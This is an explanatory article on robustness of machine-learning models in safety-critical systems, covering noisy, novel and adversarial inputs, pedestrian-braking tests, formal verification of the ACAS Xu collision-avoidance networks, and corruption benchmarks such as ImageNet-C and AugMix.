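# Robustness to clean, noisy, novel and adversarial data in safety-critical machine learning

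## Four kinds of input and the comparison with an all-terrain vehicle

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such software usually works well on inputs that resemble the examples, and *robustness* is its ability to keep working acceptably on inputs that do not. Robustness matters most in safety-critical systems. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines these as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, radiotherapy machines, train brakes and collision-avoidance systems in cars.

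Engineers in those fields design for failure rates far lower than learned models achieve. The best image classifier that the National Academies cite assigns 97.0% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, to the right category. Its 3.0% error rate is thirty million times the one in a billion commonly required of safety-critical systems.

That ratio is only a rough guide. The 97.0% comes from Tan and Le's 2019 paper on the EfficientNet classifiers, which counts a photograph as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses, so it overstates the classifier's accuracy. Classifier scores also measure errors per picture, while safety engineers often count them per hour of operation. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 10⁸ hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway.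 Counting per hour would probably widen the gap, since a camera takes many thousands of pictures an hour. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that designers must build systems that are safer than their learned parts, for instance by adding radar to a camera.

### Examples in place of a specification

To build a system that detects pedestrians through a car's camera, developers gather photographs of streets, and people draw a box around every pedestrian and label it "pedestrian". The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model guesses the boxes and labels for a photograph. A formula called the loss function turns the mistakes in that guess (a missed person, a wrong label, a misplaced box) into a single number, the loss, and an algorithm adjusts the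 parameters slightly to reduce it. The algorithm repeats this many times over the whole collection. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss in training doesn't guarantee zero loss on the pictures the camera takes on the road.

No one in this process writes down what a pedestrian looks like, which departs from how car makers normally establish safety. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the industry's functional safety standard and found that it assumes every component has a full specification, against which engineers can check each step of the work. They asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Engineers can write parts of one, such as the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which software can use to discard some false detections. But there is evidence that rules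 capture human categories only in part and that examples must supply the rest, so a learned model may be the only practical way to build such a detector.

The training examples therefore serve as an incomplete specification, because nobody can photograph every combination of person, street, weather and light. The National Academies describe the assumption that fills the gaps as smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learned functions do not behave this way. Accidental patterns in the training data also become part of the specification. One model for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

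### Four inputs to one camera

A *clean input* is a correct recording of a situation the designers anticipated, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. (A distribution is the range of situations that occur and how often each one does.) For the pedestrian camera, this might be an adult in ordinary clothes crossing a dry street at noon. A *noisy input* has been damaged by accident, for example when low sun floods the lens, vibration blurs the frame, or a fault wipes out part of it. A *novel input* is a correct recording of conditions that the training data did not represent, such as a person riding a new type of electric vehicle that went on sale after the developers finished collecting data. An *adversarial input* has been deliberately altered or arranged to make the model fail, for example by someone wearing a jacket with a pattern that defeats the detector.

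The boundaries between the four kinds of input need some care. Fog is part of the scene, but it counts as noise here because it obscures things the model has already learned to recognize. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) classes fog as a corruption, along with blur and pixel noise.

Tests on production cars have produced a case that is harder to classify. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes trials of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 models. The cars drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing their path, either unlit or under one of two levels of added lighting. The Honda CR-V already held an "advanced" rating from the institute's standard night test, in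 which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. When the researchers put reflective strips on the dummy's limbs and joints, much as road workers wear them, neither the CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed under any of the lighting conditions. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run of the study.

The institute does not know why the Honda and the Mazda failed. The strips may have been novel, if few people in the training pictures wore them at night. Or the reflections may have interfered with the sensors, in which case the input was noisy. The difference matters because more training pictures could fix the first problem but might do nothing for the second. The same picture would have been adversarial if someone had worn the strips in order to defeat the braking, because the definition depends on intent.

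An input can also be novel because of a combination of conditions more than because of any one object. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Full high-visibility clothing did not worsen performance by day, when the cars avoided the pedestrian dummy 95% of the time, according to Carrier Management (2025). At night, the effect of the same clothing varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

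*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may contain few examples of some intended conditions. Developers may have trained the model on simulated scenes, which differ from real ones. Or situations that were rare in the training data may become common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts a medical model.

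The *operating domain*, which the car industry calls the "operational design domain", is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways by day in good weather. It need not match what the training data covers. If a manufacturer sells a braking system for use at night, road workers at night are in its operating domain even if none appear in the training images. Inputs that are in the operating domain but missing from the training data are especially dangerous, because the stated domain gives users reason to rely on the system there.

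For deliberate attacks, the corresponding statement of limits is the *threat model*, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change. Under one threat model for the camera, the attacker might have a copy of the detector and full control over a jacket, but no access to the car's computer.

### Four measures

Each kind of input has its own measure of performance. In the formulas, *f* is the model, *x* is a picture, *y* is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. For simplicity, the loss is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the average loss is the error rate. The symbol 𝔼 means "the average of".

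For clean inputs:

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Read aloud, this is the average loss over pictures drawn from the training distribution *P*.

For noisy inputs:

$$R_{\text{noisy}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(c(x)),y)\big]$$

The loss on corrupted data is the average loss over pictures from *P*, each altered by a corruption *c*, such as blur, drawn from a set *C* according to how common it is.

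For novel inputs:

$$R_{\text{novel}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

This is the first formula with *P* replaced by another distribution, *Q*. It gives the average loss on, for example, pictures from a city where the developers never collected any.

For adversarial inputs:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The adversarial loss is the average loss over pictures *x* from *P* when each is replaced by the altered version *x′* in the allowed set *A(x)* that causes the highest loss. The allowed set is the part of the threat model that defines what the attacker can change.

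Hendrycks and Dietterich present the clean, noisy and adversarial measures side by side, using accuracy instead of loss. In their adversarial formula, read literally, the attacker picks one small change and applies it to every picture. The more usual version, given above, lets the attacker choose a new change for each picture, so it is harsher.

A good value on one measure guarantees almost nothing about the others. Suppose that one pedestrian in a thousand in *P* wears reflective strips at night, and that the model misses all of these people and nobody else. Its clean error is 0.1%. If *Q* is a night-time road repair where everyone wears strips, the same model has an error of 100% on *Q*, because the average now gives all its weight to people the model misses. Dietterich points out that the guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs from the training distribution, and that the error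 can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly.

An average over corruptions can hide a failure in much the same way. A model that gets 1% of pictures wrong under each of fourteen corruptions, and every picture wrong in fog, has an average error of only 7.6% across the fifteen.

The adversarial measure tests the model on alterations that an attacker has searched for, rather than on random ones. If every picture has a million allowed alterations and exactly one fools the model, a random alteration causes an error one time in a million, and the model scores almost perfectly on the noisy measure. An attacker who can find that one alteration causes an error every time, so the same model gets the worst possible adversarial score.

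If the set of images an attacker may use includes the unaltered picture, adversarial error is at least as high as clean error. It is also an upper bound on the error from any corruption that stays within the set. This bound is of limited use on the road because researchers often allow only small changes to pixel values, and the National Academies note that real shifts, such as a change in the weather, often can't be described as simple image perturbations of this sort.

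In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) treat good performance on the training distribution as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This is a sensible rule in practice, since a model that never learned its task is unlikely to do better in fog. However, the formulas do not enforce this condition, because they allow a detector to do well on a night-time distribution *Q* and badly on a training distribution *P* made up mostly of daylight data.

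Their more useful contribution is to show that the sentence "this model is robust" leaves out which changes in the input it covers and how large a drop in performance the application tolerates. A *robustness claim* specifies the system, the changes and the tolerated drop. "The CR-V, at 25 mph on low beams, stops short of an adult in reflective strips in nine runs out of ten" is a robustness claim, and the institute's trials contradict it. Laws and standards have their own wording for robustness, but a tester still needs these details.

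### A vehicle for all terrains

Designing for all four kinds of input is like building an all-terrain vehicle. Clean inputs are like an ordinary road, and noisy inputs are like a damaged road, or a good road driven with a sticking speedometer. Novel inputs are like unmapped ground. Adversarial inputs are like sabotage by someone who has inspected the vehicle and knows which pipe to cut.

The comparison makes it easy to accept that the four measures are independent, since a car that laps a test track smoothly may still be unable to ford a river. It also suggests possible trade-offs. Tyres that grip in mud are slow and loud on tarmac, and a model hardened against one kind of input might perform worse on another. Experiments are needed to establish whether models have such trade-offs.

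In *AI Maintenance*, the IBM researchers Chen and Das (2023) compare AI models to cars and argue that both need regular inspection. A collision test corresponds to a robustness assessment during development, in which testers attack the model to find its weak points. Fitting a winter tyre corresponds to hardening the model with a more robust component. Wheel alignment stands for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and the response to a flat tyre stands for fast adaptation when performance drops in use. Chen and Das distinguish average, unseen and adversarial scenarios, and classify sensor noise as unseen.

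Chen and Das also propose six levels of robustness, modelled on the industry's six levels of driving automation. Level 0 is ordinary training. Level 1 adds good performance under natural distribution shift, and Level 2 adds worst-case robustness to a single risk, such as adversarial inputs. Level 3 extends robustness to several risks and Level 4 to all known ones. Level 5 adds human values and the ability to add new kinds of robustness automatically. The four measures don't support the ordering that the numbers imply, in which each level includes those below it. A model could reach Level 2 by withstanding an attacker's small pixel changes and still fail in an unfamiliar city.

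Their most hopeful example is the Mars Exploration Rovers, which could work on unseen terrain, they say, because engineers had developed them in comprehensive simulated environments. The lesson is limited, because terrain that resembles the simulation is no longer novel in the relevant sense, and engineers cannot simulate a condition they have not thought of.

Real all-terrain vehicles are not built for every terrain. Their makers specify a maximum slope, towing weight and wading depth, and advise owners not to exceed them. A learned system's operating domain sets similar limits. On the scale of driving automation, a Level 4 car drives itself only within predefined conditions, and only Level 5 has no such limits. Designers who take "all-terrain" literally may aim for a machine with no stated limits, whereas a safety engineer would start by stating them.

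The comparison fits sabotage even less well, because terrain does not adapt to the vehicle. A river does not get deeper when the maker raises the engine's air intake, but an attacker who learns of a new defence looks for a way around it. A test against last year's attacks therefore measures resistance only to those attacks. The maximum in the formula is taken over the loss of one particular *f*, so a changed model has a new worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that new attacks often defeated new defences quickly, with some exceptions for small images.

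### Coping with a hard input and recognising one

A driver usually knows when the paved road has ended, but an ordinary classifier assigns every picture to one of its known categories, even if the picture belongs to none of them.

A system can handle a hard input safely if the model still gives the right answer, or if the system detects that the model is unreliable and takes a safe *fallback* action, such as stopping or handing over to a person. The National Academies treat these as separate abilities, using "robustness" for accuracy under a known range of disturbances and "competence modeling" for detecting inputs outside what the model was trained to handle (more commonly called *out-of-distribution detection*). In their example of a fallback, a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car does not need the answer at once, so it can slow down and move closer,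 turn up its headlights if it is dark, and leave a very wide margin if the object is novel and looks capable of moving.

If the model is wrong on 40% of unfamiliar inputs, and the detector catches 95% of those errors in time for a fallback, then 2% of unfamiliar inputs still end in an undetected error. That is a twentyfold improvement, but the overall rate of undetected errors is still far above one in a billion unless unfamiliar inputs are extremely rare.

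Detectors also tend to fail for the same reason as the models they guard. A network learns the features its training task requires, so a new object that differs in other ways can produce nearly the same internal values as a familiar one. Dietterich describes an experiment in which a network learned six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and was then shown pictures from the other four. Training had pushed the familiar classes outwards into clusters in the network's feature space. Most of the new pictures stayed near the centre, where a detector could pick them out, but many landed inside the clusters, where the learned features could not distinguish them from familiar pictures. Dietterich concludes that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

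A more sensitive detector catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms. For the pedestrian camera, a false alarm means braking hard with traffic behind when no pedestrian is there. Designers have to choose a threshold using a sample of the unfamiliar inputs they could think of. As the National Academies point out, nobody can check before deployment whether that sample represents the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

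The fallback must also be safe. Handing control to the driver is safe only if the driver is paying attention. Salay and colleagues warn that people who overestimate an automated system stop monitoring it, and that growing automation can erode the skill they need to step in. Handover is even harder with an emergency brake, because there may be no time left for it when the brake must act.

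## Anticipated inputs: proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The developers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, had a table that scores each possible response to 120 million situations in which another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The table is much closer to a specification than the examples used to train a pedestrian camera, which are needed because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers later trained small neural networks to reproduce the table, and those networks became a standard test case for proving mathematically that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests.

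The small number of inputs makes such proofs feasible. A photograph contains thousands or millions of values, while ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
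| v_own | the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second |
| v_int | the intruder's speed, in feet per second |
| τ | seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | the previous advisory |

A clean input is a correct measurement of an encounter within the ranges the table covers. For each encounter, the table scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the best score.

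### From a table to 45 networks

The neural network was meant to save storage. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed some entries where the scores vary smoothly, but the table still needed over 2 GB, too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft. Modern hardware could hold it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. A version under 120 MB would fit on the existing computers.

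Julian and his co-authors first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters. It needed only 2.4 MB but took fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Only one of these runs for a given encounter, which reduced the time to that of the table.

Each small network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores. The version other researchers have since studied has six hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 50 units each and about 13,000 parameters. It is a prototype, and the tables remain the reference for the real system.

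### Searching for a violation

The table covers only a grid of encounters and treats any other encounter like the nearest grid point. A network computes separate scores for every combination of speeds, angles and distances, so testing all 120 million grid points would still leave the inputs between them unchecked. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the region or finds one that violates it.

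The method depends on the networks' simple arithmetic. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Apart from the ReLUs, the whole network is a set of linear equations.

Reluplex combines these equations with the limits of the region and the opposite of the property, then looks for numbers that satisfy them all. If none exist, the property holds. Reluplex does most of this search with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear constraints. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one by one. When a unit has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's sum is positive and one where it is negative, and examines each separately.

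Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. The third, φ₃, concerns an intruder that is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In their version the lowest score wins, so the property is:

$$\left.\begin{array}{l}1500\le\rho\le 1800,\quad |\theta|\le 0.06,\quad \psi\ge 3.10\\ v_{\text{own}}\ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge 960\end{array}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}}>\min\,(s_{\text{weak left}},\,s_{\text{weak right}},\,s_{\text{strong left}},\,s_{\text{strong right}})$$

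Here *s* is the score of an advisory. The formula must hold for every combination of real numbers within the limits.

Reluplex proved φ₃ on all 42 networks to which the property applied. It proved six of the ten properties on every network tested, and a seventh on 41 of 45 networks, timing out on the other four. Counting each property on each network as one check, Reluplex completed 130 proofs, found 36 counterexamples and timed out five times.

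One counterexample exposed a real fault. Property φ₈ covers encounters with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", and requires the network either to continue with "weak left" or to give the all-clear. After about eleven hours (40,102 seconds), Reluplex found an encounter in which the network gave neither advisory and its output differed from the table's. Simulations had already suggested the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

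### A proof by hand

A simpler technique, interval bounds, shows how anyone can prove something about infinitely many inputs. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer of two units:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Suppose the output *y* must stay below 2.5. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so *h*₁ lies in [0, 1]. The same steps show that *h*₂ also lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2] for *y*, so *y* stays below 2.5 for every permitted input.

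If the limit is 1.5 instead, the upper bound of 2 no longer proves the property. The property is still true, because *y* is the gap between the two inputs, which never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the hidden units as independent. For *y* to reach 2, *x*₁ would have to exceed *x*₂ by 1 while *x*₂ exceeded *x*₁ by 1, which is impossible.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack in the bound on *y*. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the first unit's sum lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [−1, 0], so *h*₂ is zero and *y* is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, *h*₁ is zero instead, and *y* is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so *y* stays below 1.5.

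Every unit whose sum could have either sign may need such a split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Depth adds to the difficulty because each layer starts from the previous layer's overly wide intervals. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

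Practical cases are often easier. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds frequently fixed the signs of all the rest. Even so, the proofs of φ₁ on 41 networks took 110 hours in total. Proofs also take longer for larger regions. A separate experiment tested whether small changes to all five inputs could alter the advisory at a chosen point. For one such point, Reluplex took six seconds to rule this out for changes of up to 0.01, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

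### Larger networks

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, now tracks progress in verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen verification programs, which earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The ACAS Xu set now has 186 checks, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. Three programs solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

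The winner, α,β-CROWN, tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than plain intervals. When the bounds are still too loose, it splits the case into smaller ones. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

The best program settled 80% of 200 checks on two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, roughly 200 to 300 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these checks and had removed the easiest ones beforehand. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. Some of the VGGNet-16 checks allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units little room to switch sign. The competition's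 object-detection task, the closest to a pedestrian camera, uses pictures 52 pixels wide and a much smaller network than the detector it is based on.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. One set of classifiers in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel value classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct under all such changes for 66.0% of the pictures. A network with the same architecture, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct under these larger changes for 35.5%.

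### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate for models too large for this kind of analysis. It treats the model as a sealed box. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the winning answer with probability *p*, greater than one half, then no change to the picture shorter than *R* can alter the vote:

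$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary divides the space of all pictures into those that get the winning answer and those that don't. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the original picture is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, so an attacker has to move it that far before the vote becomes a tie.

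A radius of 0.32 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it permits a change of 0.32 to one value, or of only about a fifth of one brightness level to each of the 150,528 values in a typical input to VGGNet-16. Increasing σ adds noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise and lowers *p*.

The certificate is also statistical, because the system must estimate *p* from a sample. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and *R* is about 0.80. Running a model 10,000 times for each picture would be far too slow for emergency braking. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model's answer on the original picture.

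Both kinds of certificate can rule out successful attacks within a bounded change, but a failed attack cannot. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) note in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that several common attacks are not guaranteed to find a misclassification.

### What the proofs leave out

Each proof covers only its stated region. The region defined by φ₃ is important, but it contains about one forty-millionth of the volume of a network's possible inputs. A network can have proven properties in a few such regions and still make frequent errors elsewhere. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks gave the table's advisory in 92% to 99% of the situations that required no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required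 one.

Those figures may exaggerate the fault. The tables in this comparison contain about 450 million situations, but the table that Julian and his co-authors compressed had 120 million, so the networks may have been trained on a different version. Many disagreements may also be harmless, since the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores.

A proof is also only as useful as the property it establishes. Property φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the system is designed to favour its previous advisory, even if that was a turn.

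Boniol and colleagues found a similar problem in the reference tables. Property φ₅ requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved it for a network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table also satisfies it in that case. When the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn, however, the table sometimes gives a different advisory. A network that satisfied φ₅ in those cases would contradict the table it was meant to reproduce, and someone would have to decide whether the network or the table was wrong.

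The same work weakens the original case for using a network. Boniol and colleagues stored the advisories exactly in about 12 MB, well under the 120 MB limit, using branching diagrams that merge identical branches. But the diagrams omit the scores, which the system needs to weigh several intruders at once.

If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network's advice may not suit the actual encounter. ACAS Xu allows for some measurement error by averaging the scores over several possible positions of the intruder, but the advice it then chooses can violate a property proved for the network. Suppose that two positions are equally likely, and that lower scores are better. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 1, a left turn 0 and a right turn 10. In the second, the scores are 1, 10 and 0. "Clear of conflict" is not the best choice in either position, as φ₃ requires. But the average scores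 are 1, 5 and 5, so the system would issue "clear of conflict".

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Reluplex also rounded its own calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a correct result. The 2026 competition had to specify the exact software for running the networks, because a counterexample very close to a boundary can be valid on one machine but not on another.

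The verification programs can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even a checked proof would not amount to approval for flight. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues found in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that no method for certifying machine-learning software yet existed.

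Finally, proving a property of one advisory does not prove it for a whole flight, because the aircraft turns, the intruder moves, and the system issues a new advisory every second. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories prevents collisions, and the evidence on that question comes from simulation. Across 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that their first set of 45 networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. After they changed the training, the rate fell to 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

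Under property φ₃, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn started immediately would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. To avoid the collision, the system would have to advise a turn many seconds earlier, when the intruder was still far outside the region that the proof covers.

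## Faulty data in the laboratory: image classifiers on corrupted photographs

A few inequalities are enough to describe the region that an ACAS Xu proof covers. Nobody has comparable inequalities for fog or camera shake, so researchers usually measure robustness to noisy inputs by damaging ordinary photographs and counting a classifier's errors. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They took the photographs that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers and wrote programs to imitate 15 kinds of damage:

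| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the particle nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, changes in brightness |
| Digital | changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The mildest are barely noticeable, but the harshest can remove the information a classifier needs. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the corruptions, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object.

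Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged developers from training on these corruptions and asked those who did to say so. The test is meant to estimate how well a classifier handles unlisted kinds of damage, which a camera in use will eventually produce. A network trained on the listed corruptions may learn to handle only those. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. For developers who needed data for tuning their methods, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions, including spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens.

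### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average would give the hardest ones the most weight. ImageNet-C instead compares each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E* is the error rate of classifier *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error (CE) and its mean (mCE) are:

$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c^f$$

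AlexNet therefore scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with two corruptions, giving error rates in per cent:

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fog | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New model, fog | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 245 |
| AlexNet, noise | 60 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 92 | 400 |
| New model, noise | 40 | 55 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 320 |

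The new model's corruption error is 245/350 = 70% for fog and 320/400 = 80% for noise, so its mCE is 75%. It may score better than AlexNet simply because it is better at recognising objects in any picture. To check this, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a *relative* mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every severity. Suppose the clean error is 40% for AlexNet and 20% for the new model. The relative figures are then (245 − 100)/(350 − 200) = 97% for fog and (320 − 100)/(400 − 200) = 110% for noise, so the relative mCE is 103%. By this measure, corruption raises the new model's error slightly more than AlexNet's on average.

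From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a widely used later network, error on clean photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose from 100% to 105.0%. The published figures imply average error rates on corrupted photographs of 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's lead was about 20 percentage points on clean photographs and 18 on corrupted ones, so better clean accuracy explains all of the apparent progress. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

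That conclusion depends on subtracting error rates, which penalizes accurate models because they have more correct answers to lose. If accuracy on damaged photographs is instead divided by clean accuracy, ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet, with 51% compared with 37%. Some larger networks improved even when error rates were subtracted. ResNeXt-101, with a clean error of 21.0%, had a relative mCE of 80.1%.

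Clean accuracy is still a poor guide for choosing between models. *uTHCD-C* (2026) applies the same kind of test to handwritten Tamil characters, with a different reference network. Two compact networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, correctly classified more than 97% of clean characters, but their corruption errors were 55% and 85% higher than the reference network's.

### Training on altered pictures

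The main design response is *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. In *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a program makes each altered copy as follows:

1. It picks one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another.
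2. It does this three times, starting from the original each time, to produce three altered pictures.
3. It averages the three pictures, pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. It blends the average with the original, using another random weight.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 in the original and 100, 140 and 180 in the three altered pictures. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the altered pictures average 50 + 42 + 36 = 128. If the original gets a weight of 0.6 in the final blend, the pixel ends up at 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 128, or about 123. Blending keeps the alterations varied while preventing a long series of operations from making the picture unrecognisable.

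The program makes two such copies of each photograph, and the loss function penalises the network if its answers for the three versions differ. If *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the categories for the original and the two copies, and *M* is their average, the loss is:

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\text{KL}(p_0\|M)+\text{KL}(p_1\|M)+\text{KL}(p_2\|M)\Big]$$

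The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the weight given to consistency.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation from AugMix that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes in contrast and brightness. AugMix still lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6% baseline comes from a network they trained themselves. Compared with the 76.7% in the original ImageNet-C results, the gain is 8.3 points instead of 12.2.

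On a corrupted version of the small CIFAR-10 photographs, random operations alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it further to 11.2%. Calibration also improved, with the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on corrupted pictures shrinking from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points across four networks. This matters for any system that relies on the model's confidence to decide when to use its fallback.

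### Gains on other kinds of damage

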